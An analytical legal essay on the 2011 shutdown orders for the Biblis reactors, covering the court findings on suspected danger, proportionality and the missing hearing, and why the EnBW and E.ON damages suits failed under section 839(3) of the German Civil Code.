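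Hesse could hardly have argued that the threat was so serious that the law left it no choice, and therefore nothing to weigh, because it had not identified a specific weakness. The ministry did not act as if it believed this either, since two weeks after the shutdown it acknowledged that RWE was legally free to run Biblis A again.

The ministry had plenty of facts to weigh. According to the Hessischer Landtag, an outage at Biblis A was due to start on 17 June and last until 31 January 2012. RWE planned to use it to carry out safety requirements known as the *Weimar-Auflagen*. The ministry could have stopped the reactor early because this work was unfinished. It could equally have concluded that, because the reactor would soon be off for more than seven months, inspectors could study the documents first and examine the plant during the outage. The ministry would have had to explain either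 decision, and a court could have reviewed it.

Biblis B, by contrast, was already offline for an overhaul, which RWE was using to act on the results of its periodic safety review. RWE did not plan to restart the reactor before 22 May. The ministry could have postponed its decision until shortly before that date, when the first results of the federal review were due. Uniformity with other states was not a good enough reason to impose an immediate ban on restarting a reactor that was due to stay offline for another two months.

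### Why the shutdown was disproportionate

Schulze assumed that the order's purpose had to be to remove the dangerous condition itself, and he argued that a shutdown was unsuitable because it could not do this. The reactors at Fukushima had shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat and melted because the cooling had failed. A reactor that has been switched off still needs a secure power supply for cooling, so on this argument the order would not have protected anyone from the kind of accident that prompted it.

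This argument goes too far. Nuclear fuel still produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat output immediately after a shutdown, but less than 1 per cent a day later, and the figure keeps falling. If the power fails at a reactor that has been off for weeks, the staff have much more time to restore cooling than they had at Fukushima. The shutdown considerably reduced the risk, and a measure can be suitable even if it does not remove a risk entirely.

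Rebentisch, another critic whom Schulze cites, objected that under general police law, an authority that only suspects a danger may normally take only measures that help to clarify the suspicion. The safety review could do that, but switching off a reactor does not show whether its emergency generators work. Schulze was more cautious. He believed that suspected danger in nuclear law counts as part of danger, in which case the authority can go beyond investigation. His view seems better, because the provision expressly allows temporary stops. Supervisors most commonly use these to gain time for a check, and Rebentisch's rule would prevent most of them from doing so.

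The order looks weakest on the question of whether a milder measure would have worked. Schulze and Rebentisch both treated a shutdown as a last resort. The federal government wanted to check all 17 reactors but planned to keep only eight shut down during the review, so experts could evidently review a German reactor while it was running. To justify shutting Biblis down, the ministry needed to explain why it was more dangerous during the review than the reactors left running, and its only basis for this was the reactor's age. The ministry could also have considered additional backup equipment or a shorter shutdown for the inspections that required one.

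The length of the shutdown also had no visible connection with the Reactor Safety Commission's work. The federal government chose the three-month period more than two weeks before the commission decided what to examine, and the commission finished a month before the period ended. An order lasting until the commission reported, with a duty to reconsider it then, would have achieved the same purpose at a lower cost to RWE.

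In the final weighing of burden against benefit, the authorities could cite the extreme damage that a reactor accident can cause. This is a serious argument, but it applies to every reactor whenever it is running. The ministry needed a reason to think that an accident at Biblis had become more likely, or that the authorities had previously underestimated its likelihood.

The finding on proportionality therefore depends heavily on the lack of facts about Biblis. The same three-month shutdown might well have been proportionate if there had been evidence of a particular defect in the emergency power supply. The judgment does not mean that three months is always too long, or that a court will always put an operator's income ahead of a precaution.

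### Whether Hesse could have justified a shutdown

Some critics thought the authorities had good reasons to shut down Biblis but failed to use them. Becker (2013), in an *Editorial* for the energy-law journal ZNER, called it strange that the federal government and the states had avoided what he considered the real justification, the poor protection of old reactors against a terrorist attack with an aircraft. Investigations of this risk, with Biblis B as one of the reference plants, had ended in 2002. Becker also mentioned the earthquake risk at Biblis. He had taken part in several proceedings about it and said it had always been a major point of dispute.

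Becker could point to a precedent from April 2008, when the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a store for radioactive waste at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. According to Becker, the court allowed local residents to sue because inadequate protection against a deliberate aircraft crash gave rise to a suspected danger. Nobody cited this judgment in support of the shutdown orders, although it seemed to fit them perfectly, since they relied on a suspected danger and on scenarios that the authorities had not considered.

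Later decisions showed that a challenge based on aircraft risk could succeed. The higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein annulled the licence for the Brunsbüttel storage facility on 19 June 2013 (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht, 2013). The radiation newsletter Strahlentelex (2015) reported that the Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment in January 2015 and that the licence had failed because the required safety proofs were missing.

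These cases support Becker less than they seem to. The 2008 ruling concerned whether residents could sue, which requires them to show only that a violation of their rights is possible. The later decisions concerned a licence, and a licence is unlawful if nobody has shown that the facility has the necessary protection. When supervising an existing reactor, however, the authority has to show why it may intervene. Hesse could have cited the missing protection at Biblis as grounds for suspicion, but it would still have had to assess how serious the problem was.

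By 2011 the authorities had known the results of the aircraft investigations for about nine years. This does not necessarily rule out the results as a ground for intervention. Ossenbühl, one of the scholars who required something new, accepted dangers that had become known after the licence was granted, and the 2002 results were much more recent than the Biblis licences. But RWE would certainly have asked why a risk that had been tolerable for nine years required a shutdown within days. The earthquake risk raises the same difficulty, since people had long argued about it.

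Becker suspected that the omission was deliberate. He noted that Hennenhöfer, whom he identified as the author of the federal letter, had strongly attacked the 2008 judgment in a 2010 article, and asked whether the order was meant to contain a built-in breaking point. Hennenhöfer's criticism plausibly explains why he did not rely on the judgment, but it is not evidence that he wanted the order to fail. A more ordinary explanation is that the authorities had only a few days to write the orders, in a moratorium Gärditz calls hasty, and that citing the aircraft risk would have caused them difficulties. They would have had to explain why they had tolerated the risk since 2002 and why parliament had extended the reactors' lives three months earlier. It would also have been difficult to let the reactors restart after the three-month review, because the protection of the buildings would not have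 improved in that time.

Becker's argument does show that the judgment has a limited meaning. The authority has to show that the conditions of section 19(3) exist, and a court cannot use the authority's latitude in judging a danger on its behalf. If the ministry has not properly assessed the plant, the court cannot uphold the order, whatever an assessment might have revealed. The finding that the conditions did not exist therefore does not mean that the court examined Biblis and found it safe.

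The same is true of the finding on discretion, which concerns how the ministry reached its decision. Section 114 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure allows an authority to add to its discretionary reasons during a lawsuit, but not to supply a weighing that never took place. The finding on proportionality comes closer to a judgment on the measure itself, but it still depends on how great the risk was, and the ministry had given the court very little basis for assessing it.

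The judgment therefore supports the conclusion that Hesse had not given an adequate reason for the shutdown, but it does not establish that no adequate reason existed. The best evidence for that stronger claim comes from outside the judgment, in de Witt's testimony about the Reactor Safety Commission's results. Even if his summary was accurate, the commission reported two months after the orders, so its results could not show what the ministry had reason to suspect on 18 March.

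Hesse could have tried to correct the substantive defects while the shutdown was still in force by examining Biblis and replacing the orders with better-reasoned ones. Instead, it left the original orders in place until they expired. The Federal Administrative Court later reviewed none of the three substantive findings because the lack of a hearing was enough to uphold the judgment.

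## The missing hearing and the Federal Administrative Court's decision

The Kassel court's procedural ground was simpler than its substantive ones, but it decided the rest of the litigation over the orders. Hesse's environment ministry had shut down Biblis without first giving RWE a proper chance to comment. Hesse could have defended the orders on this point by showing that the law did not require a hearing in this case, that RWE had in effect had one, that the ministry had made up for it later, or that its absence had made no difference. Any of these defences would have been enough, but the court held the orders unlawful, so none can have succeeded.

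### Whether the ministry had to hear RWE

The ministry's officials accepted that section 28 normally required a hearing, because an order that stops a licensed reactor interferes with the operator's rights. Matthias Ullrich, who wrote the first draft of the Biblis A order on 16 March, included a passage about RWE's comments, with gaps for the dates of the letters and for the ministry's response. By the next morning he had replaced the passage with a statement that a hearing was unnecessary.

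The ministry justified the missing hearing with the general exception in section 28(2), which applies if the circumstances of the case do not call for one. In a memo on 28 February 2013, the day after the judgment, Ullrich's colleague Günther Veit argued that RWE had known what the ministry would order, under which provision, because of which events and for what purpose. Röttgen had named both reactors in public on 15 March, and RWE had announced the same day that it would shut down Biblis A. Veit told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that a letter inviting comments would have been a formality in an almost public procedure.

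Veit was right that the order cannot have surprised RWE, but a hearing also lets the authority learn what the operator knows before it decides. Veit's own memo lists clarifying the facts among the purposes of a hearing, and RWE's knowledge of the plan did not help the ministry do that.

RWE also could not have commented on the ministry's reasons in its press release, which it issued on 15 March. The federal ministry sent the states the reasons for the shutdown on the afternoon of 16 March, so RWE was responding to a political decision before the authorities had told it why they suspected a danger at its plant. RWE had not agreed that the shutdown was justified either. According to Ullrich, it wrote in the press release that it took note of the federal government's wish, and it later announced that it would examine the orders.

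The narrower exceptions to the hearing requirement were even less suitable. Hesse issued two similar orders, too few to count as a large number, and RWE had supplied no facts that the ministry could have accepted.

Hesse was at least open about omitting the hearing. The other three states did not mention a hearing in their orders, whereas Hesse's officials wanted to record that they had considered one. This was sensible, because section 28(2) lets the authority decide whether to skip a hearing, and that decision needs a reason. But the ministry's reason was that RWE already knew about the order, and it did not claim that there was no time for a hearing.

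### Whether urgency was an excuse

Urgency would have been the more obvious justification. The table shows how the ministries used the time between the announcement and the orders.

| Time in March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | The federal government announces the moratorium. |
| 15 March | The government announces that the seven oldest reactors will go offline. RWE announces that it will shut down Biblis A. |
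| 16 March, 14:19 | The federal ministry sends the states its reasons for the orders. |
| 16 March, 19:09 | Ullrich sends Finke a first draft with gaps for RWE's comments. |
| 17 March, 9:45 | Ullrich sends a second draft without a hearing. |
| 18 March, 12:51 | The ministry faxes the orders to RWE. |

About 46 hours passed between the federal letter and the fax. Puttrich testified that officials had told her a hearing would cause considerable delay. Finke, who had recommended one, thought the ministry probably could not have completed it by 18 March. He expected an open-ended discussion with RWE, and Hesse would also have had to consult the federal ministry about RWE's answers.

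Gerrit Niehaus, who headed the federal ministry's working group for nuclear supervision, had planned a hearing within the same period. After the meeting of 15 March, he asked his staff to draft a letter to the states with a short deadline for comments. Since the states were to issue the orders on Friday 18 March, he wanted the operators to reply by noon that day. He told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that the replies would have concerned general questions rather than technical details, so the authorities could have dealt with them within hours. Hennenhöfer instead used another unit's draft, which did not mention a hearing.

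Niehaus's proposed deadline was 51 minutes before Hesse sent its fax. Even if the ministries had needed the whole afternoon to consider RWE's reply, they could have issued the orders the same day. Finke's concern about a long discussion is understandable, but in a hearing the authority can set a deadline, read the reply and decide, without having to negotiate until the company is satisfied.

German courts interpret the urgency exception narrowly. As a rule, it applies only if even a very short deadline for comments would probably make the measure come too late, for example when an authority discovers a leaking pipe. In March 2011, however, the authorities had let Biblis A run for a week after the accident and for three days after announcing that it would stop. The federal ministry's letter of 16 March also described the safety of German reactors as undisputed so far. It would therefore have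 been hard to argue that another few hours of operation were too dangerous.

The shutdown order for Biblis B was not urgent, because the reactor was due to stay offline for another nine weeks. The ministry could have given RWE a month to comment with no risk of the reactor running in the meantime.

Under section 28(2), an authority can also rely on a public interest in an immediate decision. The governments wanted the states to act uniformly, and after Fukushima they were under great pressure to act quickly. But uniform action did not require every operator to receive its order at the same hour. EnBW and E.ON had taken reactors off the grid before 18 March, so waiting another half-day at Biblis would not have made the shutdown noticeably less uniform.

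Section 28(3), which prohibits a hearing if there is a compelling public interest against it, was even less relevant. It covers cases where the hearing itself would do harm, for example by warning someone who could then destroy evidence. RWE already knew about the shutdown, as the ministry emphasised in the order.

### Whether political talks counted as a hearing

The ministry had written that it could do without a "formal" hearing. Ullrich explained that he had chosen the word in case RWE had already commented informally. Merkel had told journalists on 14 and 15 March that the government was in talks with the operators, and Bouffier had described the talks as intensive. De Witt, who had approved the passage before the ministry issued the orders, still believed when he testified that these contacts amounted to a hearing.

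The Hessian Administrative Court disagreed. Ullrich told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that the judges had required the responsible authority, which they considered to be the state authority, to take the initiative. He said this was new to his department, which had thought the federal ministry was also responsible.

The court's view follows from the division of powers in nuclear supervision, under which only the state acts towards the operator. Talks between the Chancellor and the heads of the utilities therefore could not replace an invitation from Hesse to comment. Otherwise, RWE could not have known which of its conversations with politicians were part of a legal procedure and which were lobbying.

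The argument also lacked evidence. Ullrich conceded that nobody had given the ministry precise information about the talks, so it could not claim in the order that RWE had commented on the shutdown of Biblis during them. He called this the weakness of the passage. Even an informal hearing must give the company a chance to address the facts relevant to the decision, and the authority must know how the company responded, but Hesse's ministry knew only that some kind of talks had taken place.

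### Whether Hesse made up for the hearing

The missing hearing made the orders unlawful but not void. An order is void only if its defect is so serious that it conflicts with fundamental constitutional principles or the basic values of the legal system, according to a worked exercise in administrative law published by Mohr Siebeck (2023). A missing hearing cannot be that serious, because section 45(1) no. 3 allows the authority to hold it later. In the exercise, the authority invites the claimant to comment after he has sued. RWE therefore could not simply ignore the orders, and Hesse could still correct its mistake.

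The ministry never did so, although it had several opportunities during the three months. RWE sued on 1 April, and the ministry wrote to the company the same day about a possible restart. It could have used that letter to ask for RWE's comments on the shutdown and promise to reconsider the orders in light of them. It had another good opportunity on 16 May, when the Reactor Safety Commission's results gave the ministry and RWE specific findings to discuss.

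Niehaus had hoped that the authorities would similarly use the moratorium to correct the substantive defects. He pointed out that an order with continuing effect needs a justification for as long as it applies. He thought the orders were obviously unlawful at first, but that the safety review could still have supplied the missing reasons. A late hearing would have suited such a plan.

By the time of the judgment, it was too late to hold the missing hearing, even though section 45 allows a late hearing during court proceedings. The ministry must still be able to reconsider its decision after hearing the company, and once the orders expired on 18 June 2011, there was no shutdown left to lift or shorten. With a short emergency order, an authority therefore has much less time in practice to correct this mistake than the lawsuit takes.

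### Whether the error was harmless

Section 46, which bars courts from annulling an order over an obviously harmless procedural error, did not help Hesse. After June 2011, RWE sought only a declaration that the orders had been unlawful, and the wording of section 46 does not prevent such a declaration.

Hesse could have argued that the provision should apply anyway. If a harmless error does not entitle a company to have an order annulled while it is in force, it seems odd that the company should win on the same error after the order expires. But even then, Hesse would have had to show that the error was obviously harmless. Section 19(3) left the ministry a choice rather than dictating a three-month shutdown, and it would have been very difficult to show that nothing RWE might have said could have affected that choice.

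### The decision of 20 December 2013

The Hessian Administrative Court refused Hesse leave to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. Hesse filed a complaint against the refusal in each of RWE's two cases, which Schmitt and colleagues list as 7 B 18.13 and 7 B 19.13. The Federal Administrative Court uses B for complaints and C for appeals. It rejected both complaints on 20 December 2013, so there was never an appeal in the Biblis case.

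Section 132(2) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure provides for leave if the case raises a legal question of fundamental importance, the judgment departs from a decision by one of the highest courts, or the lower court made a procedural error that could have affected its judgment. If the lower court based its judgment on several independent grounds, the party seeking leave must show one of these reasons for each ground.

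The rule prevents appeals that could not change the outcome. Even if Hesse had been allowed to appeal on section 19(3) and had won, the orders would still have been unlawful because of the missing hearing.

According to the Hessischer Landtag report, the Federal Administrative Court found that the missing hearing was enough by itself to support the Kassel judgment. Hesse had shown no reason to grant leave to appeal on this ground, so the court did not examine the three substantive findings.

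The result was unfortunate for Hesse, because section 19(3) offered a much better prospect of leave to appeal. The highest courts had not settled whether a suspected danger was enough, and the answer mattered to every nuclear supervisory authority in Germany. The dispute about the hearing depended largely on who had said what to whom during one week in March 2011, and such facts rarely raise a question of general importance. Hesse had acted under its own procedural law, but this did not prevent review, because the Federal Administrative Court can also review state provisions whose wording matches the federal Act.

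The rejection made the Kassel judgment final, so Hesse could no longer dispute in the administrative courts that the orders had been unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court's decision is limited as a precedent, however, even on hearings, because a court that refuses leave to appeal examines only the reasons given in the complaint. The court found no reason in Hesse's complaints to hear an appeal about the hearing, but it did not necessarily endorse all of the Kassel court's reasoning on section 28.

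### What the press got wrong

The court announced its decision in January 2014, and some reports misrepresented it. The nuclear news agency NucNet reported in *German Court Rules Forced Biblis Shutdown Illegal*, dated 14 January, that the Leipzig court had confirmed the Kassel ruling on appeal and found that the order lacked an appropriate legal basis. World Nuclear News also described the decision as a ruling made that day on an appeal by Hesse.

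Both reports are right that Hesse lost and that the Kassel judgment stood. But the finding about the legal basis came from the Kassel court, and the Federal Administrative Court did not confirm it. NucNet also dated the Kassel judgment to the previous month, although it was almost eleven months old. The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig had issued its decision the previous month, so the agency may have confused the two dates.

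Because of the mistake about the legal basis, a reader of these reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that Germany's highest administrative court had decided when a supervisory authority may temporarily stop a nuclear reactor. Lawyers can cite the Kassel judgment on this question, and it deserves some weight because it comes from a higher administrative court. But another higher administrative court could interpret section 19(3) differently without contradicting the Leipzig decision.

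### Whether a hearing would have mattered

Several of the officials involved considered the hearing unimportant. Finke told the Hessischer Landtag inquiry that Hesse would certainly have issued the same order whatever RWE said, because the federal ministry would have insisted on it. He called the situation absurd. Niehaus had wanted a hearing, but he also thought it hardly conceivable politically that RWE's comments would have changed the outcome. De Witt considered the substantive defects much more serious than the missing hearing.

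Gärditz discusses the relevance of procedural errors and plant safety in his commentary on the decision in 7 B 18.13. His account of the background partly supports the officials, since he writes that the federal government directed Hesse to shut down the reactors. If the federal government had already made the decision, an invitation to comment from Hesse's ministry may seem pointless. It may also seem strange that a missing letter could defeat a measure intended to protect millions of people from a nuclear accident.

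The concern about safety is easier to answer, because section 28 lets the authority act without the operator's comments when waiting for them would be dangerous. The courts therefore don't need to excuse a missing hearing when there was time for one. A hearing can also improve a safety decision. The operator usually knows the current condition of its plant best, and its answers may show that a suspected weakness does not exist or is worse than the authority thought.

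The claim that the result was already decided is harder to answer. Finke was probably right that RWE could not have prevented the shutdown. The Chancellor and the state premiers had publicly committed themselves to it, and RWE had already promised to comply.

Hesse cannot justify the missing hearing by saying it would have ignored the operator's answer. If courts accepted this argument, an authority would have less need to hold a hearing the more firmly it had made up its mind, and the companies that most needed a hearing would lose it. The explanation also shows a second error. The ministry had a duty to weigh whether and how to use section 19(3), and it failed to do so if it would have issued the same order whatever the operator said.

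It also makes little difference here whether the decision really belonged to Hesse or to the federal ministry. Röttgen insisted that the states were free not to issue the orders if they considered them unlawful. If so, Hesse could have acted on RWE's comments itself. If the federal ministry had taken over the decision, Hesse could have forwarded the comments to it, as Niehaus had intended. He wanted the states to pass on the results so that the federal and state authorities could decide together whether they had learned anything new.

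The politicians had also not settled every detail. Ullrich's first two drafts allowed RWE to restart Biblis A only with the ministry's consent, a rule the final order does not contain. In the first draft, he also began a sentence explaining why the shutdown was proportionate, but ended it with a row of dots and a question mark. He left the sentence out of the second draft. RWE could have helped the ministry assess proportionality by commenting on the condition of the emergency power supply or the timing of the planned outages. It could also have pointed out that an immediate ban on restarting Biblis B served no purpose in March. The governments could have accepted this point without giving up the moratorium.

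De Witt's view that the substantive defects were decisive is plausible, because the Kassel court considered them sufficient by themselves. But the missing hearing kept the Federal Administrative Court from reviewing those findings. If RWE had been properly heard, Hesse could have sought leave to appeal on section 19(3) alone. Skipping the hearing saved the ministry at most a few hours in March 2011, and it lost its best chance of having the highest court consider that provision. Hesse might still have failed there, because the ministry had so few facts about Biblis that the order was probably inadequate on any reading of section 19(3).

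## Why EnBW and E.ON lost their damages suits

The Kassel judgment concerned only Hesse's orders against RWE. EnBW and E.ON had received similar orders from other states in March 2011, but neither company challenged them. Both sued for damages in late 2014, after the Federal Administrative Court had rejected Hesse's complaints. EnBW said that the reasons in RWE's successful case also applied to its own, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016). The regional court in Bonn also considered the order against EnBW unlawful, but it dismissed the claim in April 2016 because the company had not gone to court in 2011. The regional court in Hannover dismissed E.ON's claim in July for the same reason.

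### The conditions of official liability

An unlawful order does not automatically entitle a German company to compensation. Section 18 of the Atomic Energy Act can provide compensation when an authority revokes a licence, but the moratorium orders left the licences in place. *„Moratorium“ zur Laufzeitverlängerung* (2011), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages on the operators' possible claims, therefore discusses official liability as a possible basis for claims over the temporary shutdowns.

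This liability rests on section 839 of the Civil Code, which makes an official personally liable for culpably breaching a duty owed to another person, and Article 34 of the Basic Law, which transfers that liability to the state or other public body responsible for the official. The injured person sues that body in a regional court, which is a civil court, and must establish a breach of duty, fault, causation and loss.

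The official must have breached a duty owed to the claimant, not merely to the public. The utilities could easily show this, because authorities owe the recipients of their orders a duty not to issue unlawful ones. A trader who had planned to buy the reactor's electricity would have found this much harder to show.

The official must also have acted intentionally or negligently. The research service thought negligence was possible if the authority could have recognised, on closer examination, that section 19(3) did not support the order. But officials who examine an unsettled question of law carefully and adopt a tenable view are not negligent merely because a court later disagrees.

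This would have given the states a respectable defence on whether a suspected danger is enough to justify a shutdown order, since courts and scholars disagreed about it. Their failure to examine each plant and exercise their own discretion would have been harder to defend, because nobody seriously disputed that they had to do both. Even Niehaus, at the federal ministry, at first thought the orders were obviously unlawful.

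To establish causation and loss, the court compares the claimant's actual finances with what they would have been if the official had acted properly. For an idle reactor, the difference is mainly lost profit.

The state can sometimes defend against a damages claim by arguing that it could have caused the same loss lawfully. This defence is particularly useful against procedural errors. If a shutdown order's only defect was the missing hearing, the state could argue that it would have held the hearing and issued the same order, causing the same loss. The missing hearing had been enough for RWE to win in the administrative courts, but a company claiming damages had much more need to show that the order was also substantively unlawful.

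### The duty to go to court first

Even if a claimant meets all these conditions, section 839(3) excludes liability if the claimant intentionally or negligently failed to use a legal remedy to avert the loss. German lawyers call the forbidden strategy *dulde und liquidiere*, which Lang and Lang (2016) translate in *EnBW* as "suffer and liquidate". It means putting up with an unlawful order and later claiming damages from the state.

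The state has to prove that the claimant culpably neglected a remedy and that the remedy would have averted the loss. The exclusion bars all compensation for the part of the loss that the claimant could have averted, but only for that part. This is stricter than the general rule on contributory negligence in section 254 of the Civil Code, which lets a court divide a loss between two parties who share responsibility for it.

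The exclusion is strict for a historical reason. When the Civil Code took effect in 1900, section 839 made officials pay damages themselves, and the exclusion helped protect them from financial ruin. The state now normally pays, so this reason is much weaker. The modern justification is that a court should stop an unlawful order before it causes damage.

The Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position in a 1981 case about gravel extraction. It held that property owners who consider an interference with their property unlawful must challenge it rather than accept it and claim compensation. German law also has a separate claim for unlawful interference with property that does not depend on fault. But the civil courts apply a comparable duty to use legal remedies to this claim, so the utilities could not easily use it to avoid section 839(3).

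On 4 April 2011, the research service wrote that operators had to take legal action against the shutdown orders or section 839(3) would exclude their claims. RWE had sued three days earlier, but according to media reports, EnBW, E.ON and Vattenfall did not intend to. A company normally has one month to challenge an order of this kind, so EnBW and E.ON still had about two weeks left. The research service added that any claim would be against the states, because their supervisory authorities had issued the orders.

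The paper was written for members of parliament, but the utilities' lawyers would have known about the provision without it, since it had been in the Civil Code for more than a century. Vattenfall had little to lose by doing nothing because its two reactors were already offline, and it later did not sue for damages over the moratorium.

### EnBW's claim in Bonn

EnBW (2014) announced that it would sue the Federal Republic and the state of Baden-Württemberg on 23 December 2014, eight days before the limitation period expired. It claimed 261,191,024.49 euros for Neckarwestheim I and Philippsburg 1, for the period from 16 and 17 March 2011, when it took the reactors offline, to 6 August, when the Thirteenth Amendment took effect. That comes to roughly 900,000 euros per reactor per day, close to the one million that experts had estimated in 2011.

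The court dismissed the claim against the Federal Republic because the federal government had not issued the shutdown order. EnBW still had some reason to sue the Federal Republic, because Baden-Württemberg's order largely repeated the federal ministry's letter of 16 March. Lang and Lang note that the state also said it was acting at the ministry's request and in coordination with it.

Under federal commissioned administration, however, only the state acts towards the operator. A binding federal instruction might have given EnBW a better argument, because German courts have held the instructing authority liable in other cases. But the federal ministry had only made a request. By leaving the formal decision to the states, the federal government also made it much harder to claim damages from it.

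The claim against Baden-Württemberg got further. The Bonn court was not bound by the Kassel judgment, which concerned a different order, state and company, but it found much the same faults. The state ministry had adopted a decision made by others without properly exercising its own discretion. The court also held that neither the age of the plants nor a general reassessment of risk after Fukushima was enough to show a specific possibility of damage.

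These findings helped EnBW show a breach of duty, but they also made its failure to sue harder to excuse, because a court would have been more likely to stop a clearly unlawful order. EnBW had to argue that the order had serious defects, and the state could answer that EnBW should have challenged it for that reason.

If EnBW had sued, its lawsuit would have suspended the shutdown order before any judgment. In a statement quoted by Industrial Info, the court said that a challenge could have prevented the shutdown of both plants from 16 March and the resulting damage.

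Suing could not have prevented all of EnBW's losses, since the company received the order on 16 March and would have needed at least a little time to react. RWE took two weeks to sue. If EnBW had taken as long, it would have lost around 25 million euros at the rate implied by its own claim. But it could have sued much sooner, because a claimant in the administrative courts can begin with a short document that identifies the parties and the disputed order, and supply the full reasons later. EnBW could therefore have recovered at most a small part of its claim on this ground.

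EnBW could not plausibly say it had overlooked the possibility that the moratorium was unlawful. In an April 2011 press release, it said that it doubted the moratorium's legality but would not challenge it in court. DW reported that the judge, Stefan Bellin, referred to this statement when he explained the verdict. World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim* reports that the court also mentioned it in its written statement.

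EnBW also could not easily have treated the state's letter as a mere political request. In their exam case about a very similar letter, Durner and Paus have no doubt that a minister who calls on an operator to shut down a reactor temporarily has issued an administrative order. The operator can therefore ask a court to annul it.

Finally, the court held that EnBW could reasonably have been expected to sue. EnBW might have lost customers or damaged its image by suing, but the court considered these risks matters of business policy and strategy that did not make a lawsuit an undue burden.

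### The losses after the order expired

EnBW's claim for the summer failed for a different reason. The order ended after three months, and the court held that it caused no losses after 16 June. EnBW had kept both reactors off for another 51 days, until the Thirteenth Amendment took effect. If its losses were spread evenly over the shutdown, those 51 days accounted for about 93 million euros, more than a third of the claim.

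Even if EnBW had sued in March 2011, it could still have lost its claim for the 51 days from mid-June. The policy it was following in that period did not yet bind it, because the change in the law had only been announced. EnBW did have practical reasons not to restart the reactors, since the government clearly wanted to close them for good and running them for a few weeks would have been expensive and unpopular.

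EnBW's claim for the first three months also had a possible causation problem. Lang and Lang mention reports that EnBW had declared it would shut down Neckarwestheim I voluntarily. If EnBW would have stopped the reactor without an order, the order did not cause the loss. The court did not need to decide this because EnBW's failure to challenge the order in court already defeated its claim for those months.

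EnBW filed its damages suit within the limitation period, but it had missed the much shorter deadline for challenging the shutdown order itself. DW and World Nuclear News wrote that RWE had claimed 235 million euros in damages immediately after the moratorium began, which wrongly suggests that EnBW lost because it asked for money too late. RWE's lawsuit of April 2011 sought to have the shutdown orders annulled.

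### E.ON's claim in Hannover

E.ON sued on 1 October 2014, after the other side rejected an out-of-court settlement, according to Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that advised it. It wanted about 382 million euros plus interest. World Nuclear News' *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim* divides this into 153.8 million euros from Bavaria and the federal government for Isar 1, and 228.4 million from Lower Saxony and the federal government for Unterweser, the larger reactor.

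The court indicated in April 2016 that E.ON would probably lose because it had not taken immediate legal action. On 4 July the presiding judge, Martin Schulz, dismissed the claim on that ground.

E.ON had a better answer to section 839(3) than EnBW's concern about its customers: it argued that a lawsuit would not have prevented the damage. *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (Fischer 2016) reports E.ON's argument that the plants would still have been offline long enough during the proceedings to cause it similar losses. Nuclear Engineering International's *E.ON fail to win compensation for German plant closures* also reports its argument that winning a lawsuit would have taken longer than the three-month moratorium.

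If that was correct, E.ON should have won on this point, because section 839(3) excludes only losses that a legal remedy would have prevented. The court answered that E.ON could have challenged the closures immediately and had chosen not to.

E.ON was right that a judgment would have taken a long time, as RWE waited almost 23 months for the Kassel ruling. But filing a lawsuit would have suspended the orders immediately, so E.ON's argument depended on what Bavaria and Lower Saxony would have done next.

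They could have ordered immediate enforcement, and probably would have, since the federal environment ministry had already prepared the reasons. E.ON would then have had to ask an administrative court to restore the suspensive effect, and the reactors would probably have stayed off until the court ruled.

E.ON would have had good prospects in that court. Judges deciding such an application consider whether the main lawsuit is likely to succeed, and the public normally has no legitimate interest in immediately enforcing a clearly unlawful order. The federal ministry named no defect at any plant in its reasons. A court might still have hesitated to let an old reactor restart a few weeks after Fukushima, before the Reactor Safety Commission had finished its checks. It could have concluded that the case was too uncertain for a quick ruling and that a few weeks of lost profit weighed less than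 the possible consequences of an accident.

Civil judges who apply section 839(3) usually ask how the court hearing a challenge should have decided, rather than predict how it would have reacted under pressure. A civil court that considers the shutdown order unlawful therefore tends to assume that a challenge would have succeeded. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it gives little weight to a company's realistic fear that judges would hesitate during a crisis.

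E.ON claimed that a lawsuit would have achieved nothing, and events in Hesse do not settle whether it was right. Biblis A stayed off even though RWE had sued, which fits the claim. But RWE never prepared to restart the reactor, so the state never had to show that it could keep the reactor off.

The weakest part of E.ON's argument is its claim that its losses would have been similar even if it had sued. A quick court ruling normally takes weeks, not the full three months. E.ON could reasonably have argued that it would have lost some money anyway while preparing a lawsuit and waiting for a ruling, and that the state should pay for at least those weeks. It is much harder to believe that a lawsuit would not have reduced its losses after that.

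Suing would also have protected E.ON if its pessimism had proved justified. If an administrative court had refused to suspend the order and a later judgment had declared it unlawful, E.ON could have shown that it had used the available remedies without success, and Section 839(3) would have been a much smaller obstacle. A lawsuit would have cost very little compared with 382 million euros.

### Whether the rule was fair to the utilities

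Some observers found the Hannover judgment strange because critics normally accuse nuclear companies of putting profit before public opinion, whereas E.ON had lost a great deal of money by being too considerate. *Court* (2016), an English version of a report by the German news site derWesten, summed up the judgment as saying that E.ON had not been reckless and calculating enough.

This complaint has some merit. The shutdown had wide political and public support, and the operators needed many other approvals from the authorities that issued the orders. It seems harsh to deny a company any compensation because it cooperated with a safety measure it believed was unlawful. The rule could also encourage operators to fight every precaution immediately, even sensible ones, to protect their legal position.

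Awarding damages would also have had a drawback, because EnBW and E.ON could then have complied, avoided the public anger a lawsuit would have caused, and recovered their full profits from taxpayers several years later. EnBW's April 2011 press release comes close to describing the first half of this strategy. The company doubted that the moratorium was legal but chose not to contest it. That was a reasonable business decision, but it is difficult to see why Baden-Württemberg should have paid for it.

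An early lawsuit also gives the authority a chance to correct its mistake. If EnBW had sued in March 2011, Baden-Württemberg could have examined the two reactors, written a better order or let them run. By the time EnBW sued in December 2014, the state could only pay compensation for the shutdown.

The rule demanded more of a company if filing a lawsuit was not enough and the company also had to restart its reactor. Filing a lawsuit did not take unusual courage, because EnBW and E.ON could have cited their shareholders' interests, as RWE did.

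Restarting a reactor was a much greater burden than suing. The Bonn court reasoned that a lawsuit would have averted the damage because the reactors could have stayed on the grid. A company that sued but left its reactor off would have preserved its challenge to the order, but the state could still object that the company had caused its own losses by not restarting while its suit suspended the order. An operator might have had to run one of Germany's oldest reactors against the government's declared wishes, weeks after Fukushima, to be fully protected. The complaint about fairness is most convincing here, and dividing the loss under section 254 would probably be better than denying compensation altogether.

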